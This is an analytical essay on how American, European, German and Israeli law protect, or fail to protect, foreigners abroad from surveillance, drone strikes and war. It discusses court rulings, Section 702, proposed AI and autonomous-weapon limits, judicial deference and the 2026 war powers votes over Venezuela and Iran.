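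In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled for foreigners imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay, a naval base on land that the United States leases from Cuba. The government argued that the constitution didn't protect the prisoners because Cuba was still the formal sovereign. Five of the nine justices disagreed, because the United States had controlled the base completely for more than a century and they didn't want the government to be able to avoid constitutional limits by signing a lease. They weighed each prisoner's citizenship and status, the places of capture and detention, and the practical obstacles to a hearing.

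The ruling gave the prisoners a hearing before a judge who could examine the evidence and order their release. Congress had passed laws in 2005 and 2006 to keep such cases out of court, so the judges were protecting foreigners from elected legislators as well as from the president. But some of the men had waited six years for the ruling, and Lakhdar Boumediene had spent more than seven years at Guantánamo by the time he left.

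As the Cato Institute pointed out, the justices didn't decide whether foreigners held elsewhere abroad had the same right. In 2010 an appeals court denied that right to three men at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, who said American forces had captured them in other countries and taken them there. The judges relied partly on the fact that Bagram was in a war zone.

*Hernández v. Mesa* (2020) arose after an American border agent standing in Texas shot and killed a 15-year-old boy on the Mexican side of the border. American prosecutors declined to charge the agent, and the government refused to extradite him. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the boy's parents could not sue the agent for damages unless Congress allowed such claims. It did not decide whether the constitution protected the boy. Congress lets people sue the government for many wrongs by its employees, but not for injuries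 in a foreign country.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, decided the same year, concerned groups that fight AIDS abroad. To receive American money, they had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American groups had already won an exemption on free speech grounds, but the US Supreme Court refused one to their foreign affiliates. It treated it as a basic principle that foreign citizens outside American territory have no constitutional rights, except in places under total American control. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that earlier cases had not established such an absolute rule.

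Congress can still forbid officials to harm foreigners. The 2005 law that tried to keep Guantánamo prisoners out of court also banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, whatever their nationality and wherever they were. The ban protects prisoners, but not people killed by drones. Enforcement also depends mainly on the government acting against its own officials.

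### European law

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states and covers everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", which includes everyone on its territory, citizen or not. The European Court of Human Rights has had more trouble deciding which people abroad are within a state's jurisdiction.

*Banković v. Belgium* (2001) arose from NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia's state television headquarters, which killed 16 people. Relatives of the dead argued that a state's duties should match the control it has. A pilot can't provide schools for the city below, but can refrain from killing people in it. The court rejected this argument and dismissed the case, ruling that bombing a city from the air didn't amount to controlling it.

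*Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqi civilians who died in British-occupied Basra in 2003, most of them shot by British soldiers. The court ruled that because Britain had taken over keeping order there, its soldiers had authority over the people they killed during security operations. Britain had failed to investigate five of the deaths properly. The relatives of someone shot by a patrol therefore had a claim that the relatives of someone killed by a bomb might not have.

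The same problem arose in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), about the August 2008 war. The court found that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of fighting, because nobody controls an area amid the "chaos" of battle. It held Russia responsible for abuses after the ceasefire, when Russian forces were in control. Later that year, the court also held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London, so a state may have legal duties to a particular person its agents set out to kill.

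In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the court went much further. It held Russia responsible for unlawful attacks on civilians during the fighting in Ukraine and for the missile that killed 298 people on a Malaysian airliner in 2014. The judges did not see the attacks as chaos, because Russia had planned them over years to take control of Ukrainian territory and people. The judgment protects people under bombardment much better than *Banković* did. But the court relied heavily on Russia's aim of taking control, so the judgment may not help people bombed by a state that doesn't want their land.

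Russia's record also shows that the convention has little effect unless a government is willing to obey it. Russia belonged to the convention until September 2022, so one of Europe's most powerful autocracies had the same formal duties as Britain or Germany. In 2023 the court ordered it to pay Georgia about €130 million over the 2008 war, and Russia has not paid. The democratic advantage here is mostly in obeying judgments. Britain investigated many allegations from Iraq and paid compensation, but its government also wanted fewer judgments and announced in 2016 that it intended to suspend parts of the convention in future wars.

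### Surveillance of an American, a German and a Kenyan

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, has an AI system read a huge store of messages and rank people by how likely they are to be smuggling missile parts. The system gives the same score to an American in Ohio, a German in Berlin and a Kenyan in Nairobi. The agency now wants to collect everything the three write through American email and messaging companies.

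To monitor an American's communications, the US government needs a court order based on evidence about that person. For foreigners abroad, it has been able to use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind some of the programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. A court approves the government's general procedures for a year at a time, and the agencies then choose targets without asking a judge about each one.

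| | American in Ohio | German in Berlin | Kenyan in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Fourth Amendment apply? | Yes | No | No |
| Must a court approve this particular target? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a search of messages already collected need a warrant? | Usually not | No | No |
| Does the president's order on proportionate surveillance apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where can the person complain? | Ordinary courts | A special redress system | No equivalent |

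The Section 702 database includes messages that Americans send to foreign targets. Most of the argument about Section 702 is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for these messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that such a warrant would protect only "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) presents a letter from 27 groups opposing a rushed renewal, and the statements published with it are about spying on Americans.

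Pressure of this kind has helped Americans. FBI searches for their messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, while the estimated number of foreign targets rose from 246,073 to 349,823. The two figures measure different things, and there may have been more foreigners worth watching, but most of the pressure was about the FBI searches, which fell.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year in March. Agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In late November the court's ruling was still secret and a privacy group was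 suing for its release, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026). Congress was still deciding whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

If Congress never renewed Section 702, the Kenyan would gain far more than from a warrant rule for Americans. Agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, and evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. But they could still intercept messages outside the United States under presidential orders, without a court's approval. Two senior senators have asked the administration to draft a new order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Section 702.

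### Redress for some foreigners

President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 requires American surveillance to be necessary and proportionate for everyone, regardless of nationality. It also lets people complain from "qualifying states", which include the EU countries, Britain and Switzerland, but not Kenya. The German in Berlin can complain through a German data protection authority without proving that anyone spied on them. An official in the American intelligence service investigates, and the Data Protection Review Court can review the decision. The German is told only that reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy, and never learns whether there was any surveillance.

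The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an American watchdog, is supposed to check how the system handles complaints. PCLOB (2025) reported that the system had received one qualifying complaint since it opened in July 2023, and that the complaint was still undecided. People who don't know they are under surveillance have little reason to complain, so the low number of complaints isn't evidence that there were few violations.

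The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is weak too. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving one person on a board that needs three to conduct oversight, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). A judge ruled the removals unlawful that May, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling in July. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The board's staff have continued to publish reports.

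The review court is part of the Justice Department. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the European privacy group noyb, points out that the court's independence rests on an executive order that a president can change at any time. noyb argues that the whole arrangement collapsed in June 2026, when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the companies involved. American and European officials disagree. In Duball (2026), *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, a European Commission official says the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the agreement, not government surveillance. A French politician's challenge to the review court's independence is still before the EU's highest court.

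Europeans got even this much because Europe had economic leverage over the United States. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier data agreements over American surveillance, and companies needed a lawful way to move data across the Atlantic. More than 3,700 organisations now use the current agreement. Kenya had no comparable leverage. A dominant power would have less reason to give in to European pressure, and it could leave the German with no more protection than the Kenyan.

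### If another country ran the analysis

If Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, ran the same analysis, all three people would have constitutional rights against it. In a case brought mainly by foreign journalists, the German Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the constitution binds German officials wherever they act. The rights to private communications and a free press therefore protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance, though not necessarily to the same degree as people in Germany.

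The judges allowed bulk surveillance but required limits on its volume and purposes, protection for journalists' and lawyers' confidential contacts, and independent oversight. Parliament then created a new oversight body and capped bulk collection at 30 percent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks. The cap is extremely generous, but Germany still has a working foreign intelligence service, which counts against the claim that a state must give up spying to give foreigners privacy rights.

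All three people could also bring a claim if Britain ran the analysis on its own soil. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), an American in Florida and an Italian in Berlin complained about British interception. Britain argued that neither was within its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that any interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where officials intercepted, searched and used the messages. Similarly, a state owes rights to a foreigner whose house on its territory it searches while they are abroad.

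This reasoning suits AI better than a test based on holding someone, because the computers always have a physical location. But a state might avoid its obligations by moving its data centre abroad. The United States, which leads in AI, also isn't a party to the convention.

China's constitution protects the privacy of citizens' correspondence, with an exception for state security, but Chinese courts can't strike down laws that violate the constitution. So a Kenyan in Kenya has no enforceable constitutional right against either the United States or China. The United States does offer a presidential promise that its surveillance will be proportionate, and it publishes a count of its targets. These are advantages over China, but much smaller than the ones an American has.

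### Limits on AI that stop at the border

Some proposed limits on AI, like American surveillance law, protect foreigners abroad less than they protect Americans. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons within the United States, in police work as well as military operations. He sees a "legitimate case" for using them abroad against adversaries, such as Russia in its invasion of Ukraine. He would also bar the government from buying data on Americans from private brokers for mass analysis. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year likewise concerned mass surveillance of Americans, not of foreigners.

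Governments have set similar limits. A White House framework of October 2024 barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising rights protected by American law. That ban gives foreigners abroad little protection if they have no such rights. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Ukraine's need to defend itself is a good reason to let armies use autonomous weapons against invaders, but it doesn't justify using them to police a captured city, which Amodei's domestic ban wouldn't prevent. Amodei fears that a drone army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Such an army would be just as dangerous to a crowd in Caracas as to one in Chicago. A ban on using autonomous weapons to control civilians anywhere would protect both crowds and still let Ukraine defend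 itself.

Amodei's requirement that autonomous weapons obey court orders may not help a crowd in Caracas, because judges can protect foreigners only if there is a law to apply on their behalf.

### Whether a state owes its own people more

One defence of the distinction, which Thomas Nagel made in 2005, is that a state owes its members a special kind of equal treatment because it makes them obey its laws and pay its taxes, and does so in their name. Another is that the world works better when each government looks after particular people, as a doctor looks after particular patients. Kenya's government is supposed to protect Kenyans, and American judges can't supervise every police station in Nairobi.

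People also have good reason to worry more about surveillance by their own government. It can arrest the citizens it watches, ruin their careers or rig the next election, while a foreign agency usually can't, so most Kenyans probably have more to fear from the Kenyan police than from the NSA.

These arguments explain why a state should provide more for its citizens much better than they explain why it may do more harm to foreigners. A state can owe pensions only to its own people and still have a duty not to kill anyone without good reason. Robert Goodin pointed out in 1988 that states may even do some things to citizens, such as taxing or conscripting them, that they may not do to foreigners. If being subject to a state's power gives someone a claim against it, a foreigner living under its drones has a claim too.

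A state's need to defend itself can justify giving some foreigners abroad less legal protection. A state can't send police to arrest a hostile general, and requiring a warrant before every wartime interception could get people killed. But these reasons support weaker rules for particular threats, whereas the American approach excludes a Kenyan nurse from protection as completely as a Russian general.

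Dominance weakens the case for the distinction further. Kenya's government couldn't protect Kenyans from a dominant state, which could reach them in Nairobi almost as easily as it could reach its own citizens at home. German law is evidence that a democracy can recognise rights for foreigners abroad. But those rights would protect them only if judges were willing to rule against their own government over a secret operation that it calls essential to national security.

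## Courts that defer to the executive on security and foreign affairs

Even if American law gave foreigners abroad a right not to be killed without good reason, a man in Yemen who sued over his brother's death in a drone strike would probably lose before a court examined the strike. American judges practise *judicial deference* on security and foreign affairs, meaning that they accept the executive's judgment or decline to rule.

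### The obstacles to a ruling

Anyone who sues the government must first have *standing*, which means showing that the government harmed them, or someone they may speak for, and that a court could do something about it. This is hard to prove when the harm is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages.

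Suing is also hard when the harm hasn't happened yet. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), a father tried to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom it accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. Judge John Bates ruled that the father couldn't sue on his son's behalf, because Anwar could have come forward himself and nothing showed that he wanted to sue. Bates added that a decision to kill a citizen overseas can be "judicially unreviewable", as Global Issues' *Judge Declines to Rule on Targeted Killings of U.S. Citizens* (2010) reported. A drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi the following September. His citizenship had not got him a hearing, so even people who hold rights can face this obstacle.

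A bereaved brother would have a better claim to standing, but would then face the *political question doctrine*, under which judges leave some decisions entirely to the president and Congress. In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni imam, preached against al-Qaeda in the village of Khashamir. Five days later three young men came looking for him. He went to meet them with a relative, a local policeman, and four missiles killed all five men. The family sued, saying that an American drone had fired the missiles and that Yemeni forces could easily have arrested the three young men earlier. A Yemeni security official had offered the family $100,000 and said it came from the American government, but withdrew that statement when they asked for it in writing.

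In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for a federal appeals court, dismissed a family's lawsuit. She relied on a 2010 ruling by Judge Thomas Griffith against the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed. Under that ruling, judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether an attack was mistaken or unjustified. *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim* (Loeb 2017) objects that the judges should have decided the family's claim because it was brought under a law Congress had passed about unlawful killings.

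The same court does review the imprisonment of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo, because the constitution gives judges a role in detention. Prisoners can therefore get a hearing, while the families of people killed in missile strikes can't. Brown noted that killing suspects spares the government a trial and years of appeals, which gives officials a bad reason to kill suspects rather than arrest them.

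*Immunity* is another obstacle. Nobody can sue the American government without its consent, and Congress hasn't consented to claims for injuries abroad or from wartime combat. Suing officials personally rarely helps, because the government can usually take their place as defendant, and its immunity then applies. In *Jaber*, the government took the officials' place for every claim except those under the law on unlawful killings, which the trial judge thought didn't cover American officials.

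If the case survived all this, the government could still withhold the evidence as a *state secret*. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner, says the CIA tortured him at a secret prison in Poland in 2002 and 2003. He wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Justice Stephen Breyer ruled that the government could block their testimony because it would tend to confirm that the prison was in Poland and so damage the CIA's relations with foreign services. The location was already widely known. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights had found that Poland hosted the prison and ordered the country to pay Zubaydah €100,000.

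Judges are supposed to examine a claim of secrecy more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence. But if they are satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the claim prevails however great that need is. *Supreme Court Rules in United States v. Abu Zubaydah* (Kurup, 2022) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the government wanted to avoid further "embarrassment for past misdeeds".

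Even a full hearing may not help much if judges trust the government's version of the facts. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University tracked how Guantánamo prisoners fared in court after the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that they could challenge their detention. The prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases. In July 2010 an appeals court told trial judges to be less sceptical of the government's evidence, and prisoners won only one of the next 12. The steep fall suggests that the instruction mattered, although the later cases may have been weaker.

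### Two traditions in American law

Supporters of deference often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936). Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged a company with selling machine guns to Bolivia. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice George Sutherland called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, with powers that didn't depend on Congress. The Court didn't need that claim to decide the case, since Congress had authorised the ban, but government lawyers have quoted it ever since.

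The rival tradition comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president defies Congress.

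*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) followed *Youngstown*. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, was facing trial before a military commission at Guantánamo. The Court ruled five to three that the commissions violated both the rules Congress had set for military trials and the Geneva Conventions. A foreigner had won against a wartime president, but Congress authorised new commissions less than four months later. Judges who follow *Youngstown* mostly enforce what Congress has decided, so foreigners benefit only if Congress has protected them and keeps those protections in place.

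*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is much closer to *Curtiss-Wright*. After calling for a complete ban on Muslims entering the country as a candidate, President Donald Trump cited security in barring most travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. Five of the nine justices upheld the order because security could plausibly explain it, despite his statements about Muslims. Jackson's test also favoured Trump, since Congress had given presidents wide power over who may enter. The majority rejected *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Court had accepted the army's reasons for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the majority was repeating that mistake.

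### How war changes the Supreme Court's decisions

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, tested whether these famous cases are typical. It covered about six decades of the Court's civil rights and civil liberties cases, starting in 1941, and compared decisions made during wars and other international crises with decisions in similar peacetime cases. In wartime, the justices were roughly ten percentage points less likely to side with the person claiming a right.

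Surprisingly, Epstein and colleagues found the drop only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. They suggested that in cases about the war itself, the justices stop weighing rights against security and instead ask, as Jackson did, whether the president and Congress followed the proper process.

This finding gives outsiders little reassurance. The study included few war-related cases, so it could easily have missed an effect. It also covers only cases that the Supreme Court decided. A study like this would leave out the Jaber family's defeat, because the justices declined to hear their appeal.

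### Deportation flights and tariffs

Judges have confronted President Trump over foreign affairs more than once since 2025. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country during a war or invasion. In March 2025 Trump invoked it against Venezuelans he accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a gang whose activities he called an invasion. Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to stop the deportations and turn its planes around. Two planes still took men to El Salvador, which held them in a notoriously violent prison for four months.

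The Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's order in April because the men's lawyers had sued in the wrong place, but all nine justices agreed that detainees must get a chance to challenge their removal. Twelve days later, the Court barred the government from deporting a group in Texas under the act. Vladeck writes in *The end of the alien enemies* that the government has apparently deported nobody under the act since the March flights.

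Courts still haven't settled whether Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act was legal. A panel of appeals judges ruled two to one in September 2025 that it wasn't, but the full court set that ruling aside. In August 2026, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod dismissed the case, *W.M.M. v. Trump*, because the government had removed the three men who brought it under ordinary immigration law. Her colleague James Ho would have held that judges must defer when a president declares an invasion. The Supreme Court will soon review a related question, Trump's use of an "invasion" proclamation to block asylum claims, according to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*.

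Boasberg also wants to find out whether officials deliberately disobeyed him, which they deny. A panel of appeals judges told him in April 2026 to stop investigating. The full court reconsidered that order on 29 September and often seemed sceptical of the government, but didn't say when it would rule, according to *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (Associated Press, 2026).

The Court's orders protected the men in Texas, while the men on the planes spent months in prison before any judge could help them. The judges could still stop the government from moving people it held in Texas, but they had little power over a prison in El Salvador. Citizenship can't explain the difference, since the men in both groups were foreigners whom the government accused of belonging to the same gang.

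Trump lost more clearly in the tariff case in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a law on economic emergencies didn't let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court claimed "no special competence" in economics or foreign affairs, only the duty to decide cases (The Washington Times, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that judges shouldn't read the president's powers so narrowly in foreign affairs, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

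The case concerned trade with most of the world, but the direct winners were companies importing goods into the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that lawyers asked a court in November to return $166 billion to importers automatically. The government argues that judges can't order refunds for every importer. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*, reports that importers have since sued for another $31 billion over a 10 percent levy that ran from February to July. Foreign exporters also gain from lower tariffs, but the refunds won't make up for the sales they lost.

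American judges sometimes overrule a president on foreign affairs, and foreigners in the United States or at Guantánamo have benefited. Neither of these recent cases required a judge to rule that a military attack abroad was wrong.

### Israel's ruling on targeted killings

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. Two human rights groups had challenged the policy, and they had standing because Israeli law lets groups bring cases in the public interest. The government argued that judges should stay out of military operations. The court replied that interpreting the laws of war, like any other law, is a judge's job.

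The court refused to ban targeted killing but set conditions. The army needs strong evidence that a target is taking part in hostilities. It must arrest the person instead if it can do so without too much danger to soldiers or civilians. The expected harm to bystanders must not be out of proportion to the military benefit, and an independent investigation must follow each strike. The Jaber family's main complaints were that an arrest was possible and that the missiles killed two bystanders, and these conditions address both issues.

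Israel's Supreme Court took almost five years to issue its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. According to the petitioners, strikes had killed about 150 bystanders by the end of 2005. The army itself decides whether a strike meets the ruling's conditions, and judges review strikes only afterwards, if at all. The court has remained cautious about overruling the government in wartime. In March 2025 it unanimously rejected a petition to make the government allow more aid into Gaza, largely accepting the government's account of the facts. The 2006 ruling shows that judges can write usable rules for killing abroad without stopping a country from fighting, but it is much weaker evidence that such rules save many lives.

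### Whether judges should defer

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the case for deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). The executive has intelligence analysts and military planners, can act within hours and can keep its sources secret, while a judge works slowly from what lawyers submit. Judges also make mistakes, and wrongly forbidding a strike can cause deaths, as can wrongly allowing one. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to expect judges to balance security and liberty better than the government does in an emergency.

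They argue that elected governments have reason to get this balance right, because both kinds of mistake hurt voters. Brown's opinion for the court in *Jaber* quoted an earlier ruling that military decisions belong with branches "periodically subject to electoral accountability". Deference may suit citizens who can remove a government that abuses it, but it requires outsiders like the Jaber family to trust officials who don't answer to them.

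Deference also leaves the executive to judge its own conduct. The Supreme Court established the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The air force said its accident report contained secrets, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. When it became public decades later, it contained little about secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. One case can't show how often officials make claims like this, and the privilege makes it very hard to find out.

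The need for speed is a good reason not to require a judge's approval before every strike, but it is no reason to stop a judge from reviewing one five years later. Closed hearings could protect many secrets. But officers who feared a lawsuit might hold back from a strike that would have saved lives. A dominant power could accept that risk more easily than a state fighting for survival, so the case for deference should weaken as a country's lead grows.

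Autocracies mostly lack judges who could rule against the government over a war, but some of their courts are independent in other matters. Tamir Moustafa has described how Egypt's constitutional court ruled against Hosni Mubarak's government on elections and property rights, yet in 1993 upheld the president's power to send civilians to military trials. Democratic courts are a large advantage for people a government is holding, but the American advantage over an autocracy is much smaller for people killed by a missile in another country.

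Brown wrote a separate opinion in *Jaber* saying she was following precedent she found inadequate. She thought it made sense to leave a single attack to the president, but she doubted that judges should do the same for a standard procedure the government would repeat "hundreds if not thousands of times". "If judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" she asked. She saw "pitifully little oversight" within the executive, and she called oversight by Congress "a joke".

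## Legislative control of war and of intelligence agencies

Congress has powers over war that no judge has, though Brown may have thought its oversight was a joke. *War powers* are the legal authority to start, continue or end the use of armed force. The American constitution divides them between Congress, which declares war and controls the money, and the president, who commands the armed forces.

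A legislature can refuse to authorise a war or to pay for it. It can also question officials at hearings and publicise a war's failures until voters turn against it. Unlike a court, it doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue, and it can oppose a war that is legal but cruel. Refusing money is probably its most powerful method. In 1973 Congress attached a ban on bombing Cambodia to spending bills that President Nixon needed. He accepted a deadline of 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day, more than four years after it had begun in secret.

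### The 60-day limit and the meaning of hostilities

Later in 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The president can seek another 30 days if the troops need them to withdraw safely (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The law therefore lets a president fight for two months without permission, far longer than the 100 hours that the ground war against Iraq took in 1991.

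The law also let Congress end an operation sooner with a *concurrent resolution*, which both chambers pass without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case convinced most lawyers that such a resolution can't bind a president. Congress can pass a *joint resolution* instead, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president can continue a war with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

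The 60-day limit takes effect without a vote, so a president can't veto it. But presidents can argue that an operation doesn't amount to "hostilities", a word the law leaves undefined. Barack Obama's government did this in 2011, when American forces took part in NATO's bombing of Libya for more than 60 days. It told Congress, in a letter quoted in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *CCR Refutes Administration Claim of Authority to Continue Attacks on Lybia*, that there was no sustained fighting, no American ground troops, no American casualties "or a serious threat thereof", and little chance of escalation.

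In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011), the State Department's chief lawyer, defended this position before the Senate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government accepted that American forces were in an "armed conflict" but denied that they were in hostilities. Shortly before Koh testified, the House of Representatives had refused either to approve the operation or to cut off its funding, according to JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution*.

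Koh's interpretation has some merit. Congress wrote the law to prevent another Vietnam, and NATO was bombing Libya to protect civilians from their own government, so stopping on the sixtieth day might have led to Libyan deaths. But his test depends almost entirely on the danger to Americans.

The Trump administration used a similar argument in 2025 to keep attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people. By early November there had been at least 13 more strikes, and the campaign had killed more than 60 people, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said the War Powers Resolution was about "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones carried out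 most of the strikes, and the boats' crews were too far from any American to hurt one. Although this would ordinarily be a reason not to kill the crews, the administration used it to justify not asking Congress for approval.

On this interpretation, the safer an attack is for the attacker, the less the law applies to it. A dominant power's machines could destroy a foreign city without risking any of its own soldiers, and a president could say there had been no hostilities. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, describes another way around the limit, which is to treat repeated attacks on the same enemy as separate events that each end quickly.

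### The 2026 votes on Venezuela and Iran

Congress had authorised neither the January 2026 raid that captured Maduro nor the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. Democrats forced a long series of votes on both. These were the main ones:

| Date | Chamber | Country | For limits | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Senate | Venezuela | 52 | 47 | Advanced |
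| 14 January | Senate | Venezuela | 50 | 51 | Dismissed |
| 22 January | House | Venezuela | 215 | 215 | Failed |
| 14 May | House | Iran | 212 | 212 | Failed |
| Early June | House | Iran | 215 | 208 | Passed, not binding |
| 23 June | Senate | Iran | 50 | 48 | Passed, not binding |
| 23 July | House | Iran | 214 | 208 | Passed, not binding |
| 23 July | Senate | Iran | 47 | 49 | Failed |
| 24 September | Senate | Iran | 49 | 50 | Failed |

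Five Republican senators supported the Venezuela resolution at first. Trump said they should never hold office again, and two of them switched sides within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers* (2026). One of the two, Todd Young, said the administration had promised to ask Congress before any major operation in Venezuela. The vice-president then broke the tie to block the resolution.

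Republicans dismissed the resolution on the grounds that American troops were no longer in Venezuela, although American ships were still blockading the country. Senator James Risch, quoted in the Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Senate shelves bill to block military action in Venezuela* (2026), argued that Congress can't use the 1973 law against future action unless hostilities are under way. If Risch is right, Congress can't use the law before a quick raid, because hostilities haven't started, or after it, because they have ended.

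In the House, the January resolution on Venezuela and the May resolution on Iran both failed on tied votes. CBS News' *House votes down latest war powers resolution* reports that Republicans held the Venezuela vote open for more than 20 minutes until one more of their members arrived. The tie on Iran came amid unease about a fragile ceasefire, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House Lawmakers Reject Iran War Powers Effort in Tied Vote* (2026).

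By then the 60-day limit on the Iran war had passed. On 1 May, the last day, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because of the ceasefire that began in April. Congress did not try to enforce the limit, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). Just Security (2026) argued that American operations against Iran still counted as hostilities even under the administration's definition. Six days after the letter, the United States bombed a port and a coastal city in Iran. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) said the strikes hadn't restarted the war.

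In June both chambers passed a resolution calling for an end to the war on Iran, but it was a concurrent resolution, so Trump could ignore it. It passed the Senate partly because two Republicans were absent, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American air strikes continued. In September a war powers measure failed in the Senate by one vote, with four Republicans in favour, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

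Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Anderson (2026) explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* why even this may not end the war. Democrats will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, let alone a veto, so they must wait for a bill that Trump needs.

Congress may already have a chance to restrict the war against Iran, because the government's current funding expires on 11 December. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) describes a Democratic draft that would give the Pentagon billions to replace used weapons but bar spending on force against Iran, except for defensive operations, until Congress authorises it. *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that leading Republicans were seriously discussing a deal of this kind by 6 December.

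Congress has this leverage because the Iran war is expensive. In June the White House asked for $87 billion, partly to pay for the war (Scripps News, *White House requests $87 billion from Congress for Iran war*, 2026). A president who could fight with cheap software and drones already in storage might never need to ask Congress for more money.

Opponents of the war talked mainly about what it was doing to Americans. In July Senator Chris Van Hollen complained that "Americans have been killed, and Americans are experiencing the rising costs", according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). On the other side, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read out the names of 18 dead service members and said that belittling the mission demeaned their sacrifice. Some opponents may have cared just as much about Iranians and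 chosen the arguments most likely to win votes, but they would not have those arguments against a quick war fought by machines.

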